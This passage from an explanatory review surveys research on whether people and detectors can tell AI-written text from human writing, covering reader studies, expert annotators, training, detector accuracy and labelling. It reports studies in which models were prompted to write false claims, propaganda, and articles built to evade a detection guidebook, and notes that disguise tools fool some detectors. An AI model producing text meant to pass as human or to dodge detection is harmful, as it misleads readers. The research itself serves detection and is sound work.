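The preference for ChatGPT's stories is less certain, because three human stories and three by ChatGPT are too few to represent human or machine fiction. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used 100 stories by students and 100 by ChatGPT, all written from the same set of prompts, and found that readers were less absorbed by ChatGPT's. They attribute this partly to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns. Their larger sample is stronger evidence about stories in general, although the students were not published authors and the two studies may have used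 different versions of ChatGPT.

### Which story did the machine write?

In two further tests, the Villanova researchers gave people one human story and one ChatGPT story on the same theme and asked which was which. According to TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania*, 39.93% of answers were correct in the test with 424 people and 51.97% in the test with 481. In their abstract, the researchers describe participants in both tests as "no better than chance".

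That describes the larger test fairly, but the score in the smaller one appears to be significantly worse than chance. If 424 people had each guessed once, the standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points. A score of 39.93% would then be about four standard errors below 50%, and a gap that large would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

No whole number of people out of 424 gives 39.93% (169 would be 39.86% and 170 would be 40.09%), so the researchers may have excluded some participants or scored the answers differently. Exclusions alone would probably not change the conclusion, since the same percentage would be significantly below chance with as few as 100 people.

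If the figure is right, most of those readers sensed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as readers of the poems apparently did. Weisberg says that ChatGPT's stories tended to state their message directly, while the human ones left readers to infer more from what the characters said and did. A reader who thought the clearer story was better, and assumed that people write better stories, would mistake ChatGPT's story for the human one.

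But participants in the larger test did not make this mistake overall. The 12-point gap between the tests is too large to be luck, so something about the stories, the instructions or the participants must have differed. There is too little material to treat either percentage as the normal accuracy for short stories.

People who said they were more familiar with AI did better in these tests, but people who claimed expertise in literature did not. Weisberg thinks familiarity with AI helped readers recognise patterns in its writing, such as frequent dashes. Knowing fiction well may help a reader judge a story, but it doesn't teach her what AI-generated text tends to look like. Jakesch and colleagues found no benefit from technical knowledge, but they ran their experiments before ChatGPT came out, when even programmers had little reason to read much AI-generated text.

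### When nobody asks who wrote it

Participants in all these authorship tests knew a machine might have written the text. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what happens without that warning. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you letter from a friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter for a job, or a colleague's comments on a project. ChatGPT had written all four, but the instructions didn't mention AI.

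Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness. Beforehand, some read that Alex had written every word, some that AI had generated the whole message, and some that it could be either. The rest were told nothing about the author. The researchers put the ratings on a common scale with an average of about zero.

| What participants knew about the author | Average impression of Alex |
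|---|---|
| No information | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Could be Alex or AI | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

People with no information judged Alex as favourably as people who believed Alex had written the message. Those who believed AI had written it judged Alex much more harshly, and some called Alex lazy or insincere.

Zhu and Molnar used these figures to estimate how strongly participants suspected AI. They assume that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the impressions she would have if she knew the answer. If p is the probability she gives to AI, then

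impression = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

For people who knew that the author could be a human or an AI, the impression was 0.13, which gives an implied suspicion, p, of 19.4% with the unrounded data. For people with no information, the best estimate of p is zero, and allowing for sampling error, it was probably no higher than about 6%.

The researchers think even the people who knew that a message could come from either a human or AI were too trusting, partly because 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But many of those participants had done so on only a few days. Across the whole sample, people had used AI for messages on an average of 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16%, and some of that was only editing. A 19.4% suspicion that AI wrote a whole email therefore seems reasonable, or even a little high. The people with no information did underestimate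 the possibility.

The estimate is indirect because someone might suspect AI but not think less of Alex until the suspicion is confirmed. The emails were imaginary, and people may be more alert when they are really hiring a nanny. A second experiment supported the main finding, bringing the total to more than 1,300 participants, according to Molnar's account for the University of Michigan.

Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than non-users when they had no information about the author, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was written by AI, study finds*. Familiarity with AI helped people in the short-story tests, who had to choose an author, but it may be of little use to someone who doesn't think to ask who wrote the text.

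Asking readers whether a machine wrote a text makes them more willing to answer "machine", whether or not it improves their ability to tell the difference, so laboratory questions about authorship overstate everyday suspicion. Jakesch's participants knew that AI had written some of the profiles and expressed doubt about 46% of them. Most would probably have doubted very few of the same profiles on a dating site. Hancock, who studies deception, told Stanford HAI that people are "trust-default", meaning they tend to accept what others tell them.

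Readers sometimes suspect AI authorship without being prompted. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 critical reviews of bestselling books on Amazon and found that 4.4% alleged AI authorship. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, whose readers already had the subject in mind, and about 3% for the rest. These rates come from dissatisfied readers, though others may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

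Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Others had better evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or ChatGPT's answers pasted into the text. A personal email usually offers no such evidence, because the recipient knows the sender exists and the sender can delete any leftover text from the chatbot.

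## Readers who can tell

Some people detect AI-generated text far better than most of the readers described so far, who guessed at random or trusted misleading signs. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested five such people, whose majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

### Five expert readers

The researchers took 150 articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each one, they gave a language model the title, subtitle and approximate length and had it write its own article. Readers saw the articles in random order and without titles, so that they couldn't easily match the two versions. They decided whether a human or a model had written each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph, without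 being told which answers were right.

Two groups of readers judged the first 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four people who did not use language models for writing labelled 56.7% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, a d′ of about 0.1. Five people who often used the models for writing gave that label to 92.7% of the machine articles and about 4% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.2. The two groups were almost equally confident, with averages of 4.03 and 4.39 respectively.

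The second group, whom the researchers call experts, then judged four more sets of 60 articles. The table shows the percentage of machine-written articles each expert identified and, in brackets, the percentage of human-written articles they wrongly labelled as machine-written.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
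| Expert 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
| Expert 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| Expert 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Expert 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
| Majority of the five | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |

The researchers paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they used and combined the lists into a guidebook. For the last set, they told o1-pro, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, to write articles that would get past a reader who followed the guidebook. Four of the five experts still caught at least 87% of these articles, though they were less confident.

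A single expert was correct about 91% of the time across all five sets, well short of the majority's 99.7%. Voting helps because the experts tended to miss different articles. If five readers each miss 13% of machine articles and their mistakes are unrelated, at least three will miss a given machine article only about 2% of the time.

### What the experts noticed

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations. They knew some of the words that the models overuse, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant", whereas the inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI. The experts also noticed that people keep writing "says" when they quote someone, while the models vary it with "notes" or "explains".

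Readers mentioned sentence structure in 36% of their explanations. The models often listed exactly three things, or said that something was not just one thing but another. They also tended to end on a vague, optimistic note. One GPT-4o article closed with a "testament" that served "as a beacon of hope and inspiration".

Some clues were harder to reduce to a list. Experts grew suspicious when every quoted source spoke in the same polished way as the article. Failed attempts at wit could also be a clue, as when o1-pro wrote that penguins "stand on their own flippers". One expert judged a food article human-written because it called food "chunky" and "musky".

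The inexperienced readers shared some of the mistaken ideas that Jakesch and colleagues found among readers of online profiles. They thought that people write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite is true, and they attributed any neutral text to AI.

No expert used all the available clues. About two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included someone called Emily or Sarah, but only Expert 1 noticed.

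Factual errors were not an important clue for the experts, and the researchers did not check the articles' accuracy, so the results concern authorship only.

### How the researchers found them

The way the researchers recruited their experts supports a narrower claim than the study's title, which suggests that people who often write with ChatGPT are accurate detectors in general. The researchers began with five readers, one of whom edited AI-generated text every day and performed almost perfectly. They then looked for similar readers and found ten freelancers who frequently used language models and had professional editing or writing experience.

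These ten people first judged five difficult articles, which at least three of the original five readers had got wrong. Five of the ten people failed to get four right, though this short test may have been too harsh, since a reader who is right about 80% of such articles would fail it about a quarter of the time. The other five judged the rest of the first set, and one of them fell short of the required 54 correct answers out of 60. Only four of the ten qualified, so experience alone did not guarantee success.

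The selection also means that the experts' scores on the first set had to be high, so the other four sets are a fairer test. On average across those four, the experts still caught 85.5% of the machine articles and wrongly labelled 6% of the human ones.

Skill at detecting AI text can become outdated. Expert 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, which did no harm until o1-pro used them too. Expert 3 then caught only 5 of o1-pro's 30 articles, and none of the disguised ones. Expert 2 did worse with Claude than with GPT-4o, apparently because Claude overused different words. Without feedback, neither reader could discover the problem.

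Russell and colleagues say they were looking for the upper limit of human performance. They found it for professional journalism in American English, where editors and proofreaders had worked on the human articles. Five readers are enough to show that the skill exists, but far too few to show how common it is among people who write with AI.

### Nineteen readers in nine languages

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* extends the result beyond English and journalism. Its 19 annotators judged nearly 9,000 examples from 16 datasets, including news, student essays, peer reviews and tweets. Each annotator was a native speaker of the language they judged and a student or researcher in language technology. Their accuracy averaged 87.6% but varied widely.

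| Texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Russian news | 100% |
| English peer reviews | 99.8% |
| Chinese answers to online questions (GPT-4o) | 99.6% |
| Japanese news | 86.4% |
| Russian academic summaries | 80.0% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | 50.7% |
| Arabic tweets | 50.1% |

The researchers think Wikipedia articles were hard because language models learn from so much of Wikipedia, and tweets because they are so short.

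In 17 of the 21 tests that make up the average, annotators saw a human text and a machine text together and chose the human one. This is easier than judging a text alone, because a reader who is unsure about one text may be helped by comparing it with the other. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a reader's chance of choosing correctly from a pair is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of the function z. For a single text, it is Φ(d′/2) if the reader has no bias. A reader who gets 87.6% of pairs right would therefore get about 79% of single texts right, which is far above chance but below the average for Russell's experts, who judged articles one at a time.

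Layout may have helped too. The machine texts often had bullet points and other formatting, while the human ones were mostly plain blocks of text, possibly because collecting them had stripped the formatting. Annotators also found more meaningful differences. The human texts contained more specific names, places and figures, reflected local culture and religion better, and varied more in length, structure and mood.

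The annotators then rewrote the instructions to the models, asking for concrete details and less formulaic writing. When they repeated the test on 13 of the datasets, average accuracy fell to 72.5%, which is still well above chance. A propagandist could rewrite instructions in the same way, so the original figure may be too high for text meant to pass as human.

Only one person judged the texts in 16 of the 21 tests. The English result, for example, comes from a single undergraduate who read 400 pairs of peer reviews. It shows that at least one person could tell the difference, but the researchers were not trying to show what ordinary readers can do.

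### Can readers learn?

Training has produced mixed results. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, 780 people each read five texts of about 100 words, some by people and some by GPT-2 or GPT-3. When the AI texts came from GPT-3, readers were right 49.9% of the time. They labelled about two-thirds of all the texts as human. In the 150 explanations that the researchers analysed, readers commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as on content.

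The researchers then gave another 1,170 people one of three kinds of short training before the GPT-3 test. Some read advice to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. Others judged three practice texts and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. The rest did the same with three pairs of texts. Only practice on single texts raised overall accuracy significantly, to about 55%. The gain was nine percentage points for stories, six for recipes and two for news, but none of these was significant on its own.

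Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave readers more practice but no advice. They had GPT-4o continue Czech texts of many kinds, from fiction to blogs. They showed 254 native speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one from the real continuation and one from GPT-4o's. Half the participants learned after each pair whether they were right, while the others saw their results only at the end.

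Participants who received immediate feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. The feedback group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial and more than doubled over the session. The group without feedback did not improve.

The advantage of feedback over the earlier training is smaller than it looks, because judging pairs is easier. Converted to d′, the gain from feedback was about 0.36, compared with about 0.25 from the three practice texts. Neither gain would bring an ordinary reader to the level of Russell's experts.

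Feedback probably helped by exposing mistaken assumptions. Participants tended to think that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of being right were 7.9 times as high when this was true as when it was not. With feedback, the ratio was 3.4, which suggests that they had begun to rely on other signs. A few people in the group without feedback, but none in the feedback group, were consistently wrong, as if they were following a bad rule.

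Participants who received feedback were usually right when they felt certain, while those who received none were right less than half the time when they felt most certain. This is a serious problem for a teacher who has had no such feedback and accuses a student only when she feels sure.

Yet feedback did not help Jakesch's readers of job profiles, probably because those texts contained few clues they could learn to notice. GPT-4o's Czech had more obvious faults. In one example, a character declares his love of mushrooms and then repeats "I love" in sentence after sentence. The researchers had set the model to choose the most probable word every time, which can encourage such repetition.

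It may also explain how Russell's experts acquired their skill. An editor who corrects ChatGPT's drafts knows where they came from, so each of the hundreds she sees is a labelled example. Someone who only comes across AI text in everyday reading rarely finds out who wrote it. General use of AI seems less helpful. One of Russell's unsuccessful readers worked in finance and used language models every day, and Milička and colleagues found no clear link between how often participants used AI and how well they did.

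Their experiment lasted only one session and used only one model, so it cannot show whether the participants kept what they had learned or whether it would help them with text from another model.

### Automatic detectors

Software can now recognise much of the AI-generated text that ordinary readers cannot. A detector scores each text on how machine-like it seems and labels it "AI" if the score exceeds a threshold. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews, and had four models from around 2025 write counterparts to each.

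They first measured how often a detector scored a random machine passage above a random human one, which is much like asking a person to pick the machine passage from a pair. Pangram, the best detector, did so at least 99.8% of the time for every model and kind of text. GPTZero, also a commercial product, did so 96% to 100% of the time. The open-source detector's rate ranged from 40% to 78%, but its makers had trained it to recognise GPT-2, so this result is weak evidence about newer free software. According to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago summary, open-source detection wrongly labelled up to 78% of human text as AI-generated.

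On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI text or AI text for human writing. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Pangram's error rates on short texts were generally below 1%, although it missed 2% of restaurant reviews written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It was the only detector that could limit wrongly flagged human texts to 0.5% without missing much more AI text. Tools that disguise AI text had little effect on Pangram but fooled its commercial rivals.

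Jabarian and Imas expect these results to change as models, detectors and ways of disguising AI text develop. Imitation already makes AI text harder to detect. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three commercial detectors on human writing, AI text from a basic prompt and AI text that imitated a particular author. According to The Decoder, the detectors missed at most 0.7% of the text from basic prompts, but did much worse when the models had samples of an author's writing to copy.

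Older detectors also mistook some non-native speakers' writing for AI text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. The detectors apparently responded to predictable wording, which is common in both second-language writing and machine text. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI-generated wording.

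Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false accusations if AI text is rare. Schnell imagines one that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly labels 5% of human essays as AI. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it will catch 95 of them but also accuse 495 human writers, so only 16% of its accusations will be right. If half the essays are AI-generated, 95% of its accusations will be right.

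General-purpose models now detect AI-generated text about as well as specialist software. In *Frontier models need only one text*, which a Pangram employee co-wrote, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as the latest version of Pangram. Gemini wrongly labelled one of 9,687 human texts as AI-generated, and Pangram none. Some models could also identify the company whose model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers.

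These tests included text by models released in 2026, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test of human readers. The people in Russell's study read text by models from 2024, and it is unknown whether they could do as well with today's models.

### The best possible accuracy

Readers may do no better than chance because human and machine texts are alike, or because readers overlook the differences. Training can help only in the second case. A result from statistics makes the distinction precise.

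Suppose that half of a set of texts come from people and half from a model. Let P_H(x) be the probability that a person writes a particular text x, and P_A(x) the probability that the model does. An ideal judge who knew both probabilities for every possible text would always name the more likely source. As Schnell explains, even this judge makes mistakes if both sources can produce the same text. The judge's accuracy is half the sum, over all texts, of the larger of the two probabilities, which equals

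best accuracy = ½(1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions are:

TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if people and the model are equally likely to write any given text, and nobody can then do better than chance at telling them apart. If they never write the same text, TV is 1 and perfect accuracy is possible.

An invented example with only three kinds of text shows how this works. Suppose a reader sees just the ending of each article, and the two sources choose their endings as follows.

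| Ending | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation | 60% | 10% |
| A plain fact | 30% | 30% |
| An optimistic outlook | 10% | 60% |

The differences are 50, 0 and 50 percentage points, so TV is half of their sum, or 0.5, and the best possible accuracy is 75%. A reader achieves it by answering "human" when a text ends with a quotation, "machine" when it ends with optimism, and either when it ends with a plain fact. On the same texts, a reader who ignores the endings and guesses will be right 50% of the time, and one who thinks that optimism is typical of humans and quotations are typical of machines will be right only 25% of the time.

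The formula also gives a lower bound on TV. No reader can beat the best possible accuracy, so TV must be at least twice any reader's true accuracy, minus one. Russell's experts, voting together, were right about 299 of 300 articles, which implies a TV of at least about 0.95 for those articles, even allowing for luck. The inexperienced readers were right about 52% of the time on the first 60, which implies only that TV is at least about 0.05. They had missed the differences, so their scores alone don't show that GPT-4o's articles were indistinguishable from journalism.

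However, a high TV for news articles doesn't imply a high TV for other texts. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, and that a model's distribution changes with its instructions. Adding more text to an excerpt can't make the ideal judge less accurate, and it usually provides more evidence. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) found that both people and software did better with longer excerpts, although excerpts of several sentences could still fool expert readers more than 30% of the time.

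A single tweet may contain too few clues for anyone to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. Readers couldn't distinguish GPT-3's tweets from human ones (d′ = 0), but that result doesn't show whether the tweets contained no clues or the readers missed them. Researchers would need to give the same tweets to practised editors or a good detector. If either did better than chance, the tweets must have contained clues, but if both failed, a better judge might still find some.

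## What the experiments agree on and where they differ

Ramos sorted 30 studies of text, images and voices by their researchers' conclusions. In 17 studies, with 2,285 participants, the researchers doubted that people could identify AI content more accurately than by guessing, and accuracy reportedly ranged from 28% to 67%. In six, with 916 participants, the researchers concluded that people could, and accuracy ranged from 61% to 100%. In the other seven, the researchers took no clear position and reported accuracy of 54% to 78%.

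These groups are less distinct than they sound. The first includes a study by Fiedler and Döpke (2025) in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. That is a d′ of about 0.5, a modest ability to tell them apart. The lowest figure, 28%, is the share of machine translations that 20 instructors identified when judging translations from English into Arabic. Without their score on human translations, we can't tell whether they were worse than chance or just reluctant to answer "machine". The first group also includes a study in which some participants scored 85%, well above the range Ramos gives.

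### Counting raters instead of judgments

Ramos calculated a confidence interval for each of 34 accuracy estimates. The interval was wholly above 50% for all three voice estimates, three of the seven image estimates, and only two of the 24 text estimates. Those two were the 85% figure and an estimate of 66% from a study of 576 readers of Hungarian stories.

The count for text is misleadingly low because Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, as if each person had given a single answer. With that method, the average accuracy of n raters has to exceed 50% by about 98/√n percentage points to count as above chance. Twenty raters have to average 72%, and eight have to average 85%. Two or three raters can't reach the threshold even with perfect scores. Twelve of the 21 text studies had 21 raters or fewer, so most of them could have reached it only if their raters were very accurate.

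The two physical therapy assessors who scored 97% and 99% therefore don't count as better than chance, even though they could clearly tell the difference. A score of 99%, even after rounding, requires judging at least 67 texts, and guessing would almost never produce it. Two expert poets who both correctly identified an AI-generated poem don't count either, which is reasonable because if each was choosing between two poems, both would be right by luck a quarter of the time.

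Treating each judgment as if it came from a different person would also be a mistake, because one unusually able reader could then make a whole profession look skilled. A better analysis would measure how much accuracy varies between readers and between texts, but Ramos couldn't do this because most of the studies published only pooled percentages.

The search was also limited to one database, Scopus. It returned 22,541 records, and Ramos screened only the 1,200 that Scopus ranked most relevant. The last 100 of these contained no eligible study, which reasonably suggests that few remained, but the review does not include Russell's expert readers or the 19 annotators who judged texts in nine languages. Its finding that people are generally unreliable detectors probably holds for ordinary readers, but it is weak evidence about the best ones.

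### The experiments side by side

The table lists the main experiments, first those on authorship and then those on belief. Results for the authorship experiments are the share of correct answers unless noted otherwise.

| Experiment | Text | Readers | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | News, 200 words | About 80 Americans | GPT-3 | Authorship | 52% |
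| *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* | Stories, news, recipes | Untrained or briefly trained | GPT-3 | Authorship | 50% untrained, 55% trained |
| Spitale and colleagues | Tweets | 697 people | GPT-3 | Authorship | 50% |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Online profiles | 4,600 people | GPT-2, GPT-3 | Authorship | 50–52% |
| Williams and colleagues | Tweets, news openings | 2,340 UK residents | 13 models | Labelled human | 62% for the best model |
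| Porter and Machery | Poems | Non-experts | ChatGPT | Authorship | 47% |
| Sears and Weisberg | Short stories, in pairs | 905 adults | ChatGPT | Authorship | 40% and 52% |
| Milička and colleagues | Czech passages, in pairs | 254 native speakers | GPT-4o | Authorship | 55%, or 65% with feedback |
| Kober and colleagues | Conversations | 21 women | A chatbot | Authorship | 52% unwarned, 85% warned |
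| *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* | Many kinds, mostly in pairs | 19 language specialists | Several | Authorship | 88% |
| Russell and colleagues | Articles under 1,000 words | 4 inexperienced, 5 expert | GPT-4o and others | Authorship | 52% inexperienced, 91% expert |
| Zellers and colleagues | Propaganda articles | Online workers | Grover | Trustworthiness, 1 to 3 | 2.42 machine, 2.19 human |
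| Kreps and colleagues | News stories | One group of readers | GPT-2, hand-picked | Judged credible | 72% machine, 83% human |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Propaganda articles | 8,221 Americans | GPT-3 | Agreed with the claim | 44% machine, 47% human |
| Chen and Shu | False political stories | 10 online workers | ChatGPT, rewriting | Falsehoods caught | 24% machine, 41% human |
| Bashardoust and colleagues | False COVID-19 statements | 988 Americans | GPT-4 | Falsehoods believed | 36% machine, 50% human |
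| Spitale and colleagues | True and false tweets | 697 people | GPT-3 | Truth, d′ | 2.2 machine, 2.0 human |
| Stefkovics and Gere | True and false news items | 27,000 Europeans | GPT-4o | Rating gap, true minus false | 0.45 machine, 0.43 human |

Readers without special experience or feedback mostly score between 47% and 55% when judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text, whatever the model. Much of the apparent conflict between the results on belief comes from the choice of human text for comparison. AI text did better than poor propaganda and crude political rumours, but worse than the *New York Times* and false claims that had already fooled people. In the two experiments that included true and false text from both humans and AI, readers told true from false about equally well for each source.

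### What separates high scores from low ones

Reader experience has the clearest effect. Russell's two groups judged the same 60 articles, so differences in length, genre or model can't explain why only the experts did well. However, the researchers had chosen those experts for their skill.

Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to recognize AI-generated text, since a model can supply what an expert expects a good paper to contain. In Ramos's review, 20 experienced oral surgeons judged full research manuscripts in their own field and correctly identified whether a human or an AI wrote them 54% of the time. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that peer reviewers of human–computer interaction research were not significantly more accurate than chance on abstracts.

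Readers' own accounts of their experience are a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Can Humans Tell?*, readers who reported more familiarity with fake news judged authorship more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). But almost all of those texts were machine-written, so the correlation may reflect only a readiness to answer "machine". The later *Interrupting the Chain* found that the same familiarity correlated with greater suspicion (0.20) but only very weakly with accuracy (below 0.12).

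Length does not reliably help readers recognise AI-generated text. The surgeons' manuscripts ran to about 2,500 words, far longer than the articles on which Russell's experts were nearly always right. GPT-3's news articles were equally hard to recognise at 200 and 500 words. A longer text gives a reader more chances to find a clue only if she knows what to look for. Long sessions may also tire readers, although the evidence for fatigue is mixed.

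Genre doesn't explain the extremes either. Applicants' personal statements produced some of the best results in Ramos's review and some of the worst. The two physical therapy assessors were almost always right, 17 readers of medical school applications were right 56% of the time, and eight spine surgeons couldn't tell the difference. The studies used different prompts and different human statements, so the physical therapy assessors may have had an easier task as well as more skill. Language may matter too. Readers of Hungarian stories did better than readers of English ones, possibly because models write less natural Hungarian, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

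Forewarning made a large difference in one small experiment. In *AI or human?* (Kober, Streit and Wood, 2026), 21 women held written conversations with a chatbot and a human experimenter. Ramos reports that those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot scored 85%, against 52% for those who didn't. With so few participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A warning can't explain most of the differences in the table, because participants in nearly all the other authorship experiments also knew that some of the text might be machine-written, and they still guessed. Forewarning may help more in conversation, because someone who suspects a chatbot can test it with an awkward question, while someone who learns of the possibility afterwards has only her memory of the exchange.

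Machine text is harder to recognise when researchers select it, as Jakesch and colleagues showed with profiles picked to seem human. According to *LLM or Human?*, Köbis and Mossink (2021) also found that detection of AI poems depended on whether readers saw pre-selected or random output. The selection of human text matters just as much, but researchers describe it less often.

The prompt has a similar effect and can change how dangerous the same model appears. Better prompts lowered the 19 annotators' accuracy, and raters missed far more of ChatGPT's falsehoods when the prompt asked for a convincing rewrite instead of a plain paraphrase.

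Voting explains part of the gap between Russell's near-perfect result and everyone else's, but it does little for ordinary readers. If five people each have a 52% chance of being right and make unrelated mistakes, their majority will be right 54% of the time. Voting makes things worse when readers share a false idea of how machines write. If five people are each right 40% of the time, like those in one of the short-story tests, their majority would be right only 32% of the time.

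### Does recognising AI text protect against falsehoods?

Readers can reject a falsehood without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote it. In Spitale's study, readers couldn't distinguish GPT-3's tweets from human ones, but they rejected 89% of its false tweets.

It is harder to establish whether recognising the author gives any extra protection, because a reader may notice the falsehood first and infer the author from it, as some of Spitale's readers may have done. Some people are also suspicious of texts in general. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, one group of participants consistently rated texts as both machine-written and fake, while another tended to rate them as human and legitimate. The first group would look well protected against AI falsehoods, but it would also reject a lot of accurate text.

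In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) asked 99 students at a Polish university about both the authorship and the credibility of a dialogue on exercise and mental health. Each student received one of three dialogues, which GPT-4 had written in the same format. One was accurate. Another made unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can fully replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The third relied on invented science, including electromagnetic fields from contracting muscles that realign the brain's pathways.

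Students rated the accurate dialogue 5.30 out of 7 for credibility and the two false ones 3.73 and 3.36. They noticed that something was wrong with the false dialogues but did not clearly distinguish exaggeration from fantasy, since the difference between those two ratings was not statistically significant.

After the ratings, the researchers asked who had created the dialogue.

| Student's answer | Share of students | Average credibility rating |
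|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | 61.6% | 4.11 |
| Two humans | 28.3% | 4.18 |
| Uncertain | 10.1% | 4.10 |

The ratings were almost identical (p = 0.959), and the researchers conclude that people judge content and source independently. The test does not fully support that conclusion, because it combined ratings of the accurate dialogue with ratings of the false ones. If students who recognised AI had trusted the accurate dialogue more and the false ones less, the two effects could have cancelled out, even though that pattern would suggest that recognising AI helped protect them from falsehoods. The group was also so small that the test could have missed a difference of half a point. Because the question about authorship came last, some students may not have thought about AI until they had already rated the dialogue.

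Intellectual humility is a willingness to admit that one's beliefs may be wrong. Students who scored higher on a nine-item questionnaire measuring this humility about their health beliefs found the false dialogues less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but rated the accurate one no differently (−0.04). They were no better at recognising AI. The researchers call the evidence that humility affects only ratings of false dialogues suggestive, because each condition had only 33 students and one dialogue. Humbler students may also have known more about health, which the study did not measure.

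A better way to test protection is to tell randomly chosen readers who wrote the text, so that their doubts about the content can't influence their view of the author. Spearing, Gile and colleagues did this in two experiments with 1,223 participants, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025). ChatGPT wrote a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The researchers edited the article and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a human author, Alex Kennedy. They repeated the attribution twice in bold so that readers would notice it. A control group read an unrelated article about a retiring radio host.

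In the first experiment, readers rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory. Both versions of the article, which ChatGPT had written, raised agreement compared with the control group. Agreement did not differ significantly between readers whose byline disclosed ChatGPT's authorship and readers who saw the other byline.

Some participants also read a passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and invent facts. The passage lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's own notice that it can make mistakes had no significant effect on either.

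The article argued for a disputed economic policy, so the results may not apply to a plain factual error that readers could recognise. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* has the same limitation. In that experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The researchers labelled the message as written by an expert AI model or by a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. The labels did not significantly change how persuasive the message was.

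Labels can affect judgments of accuracy, though. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) showed an AI label to half of a representative sample of British adults and found that it lowered the content's perceived accuracy. Stefkovics and Gere describe earlier experiments in which an AI label made news headlines seem less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. But *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of 47 studies, found 28 with a usable result on credibility, and most of those showed no effect or one that depended on the circumstances. Kreps and colleagues, for example, found that a warning about misleading AI content reduced Democrats' trust in a story only if the story suited their politics, and Republicans' trust only if it didn't suit theirs.

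A label that reliably lowers belief may not help readers tell true text from false. Like the *Bad News* game, it may only make them more inclined to answer "false", so they also reject more true text. A warning about poems had a similar drawback in the study by Köbis and Mossink. Rządeczka and colleagues reported that telling readers AI might have written a text did not significantly improve detection but lowered their trust in the text.

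In the second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, correcting the article's claims after participants had read it reduced its influence, while the general warning about AI again did not reduce it significantly. Only the correction and warning together removed it entirely.

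## People who check an AI's answers

Overseers have to decide whether each of an AI's answers is correct, and they can often test it or look something up.

### Training on human approval

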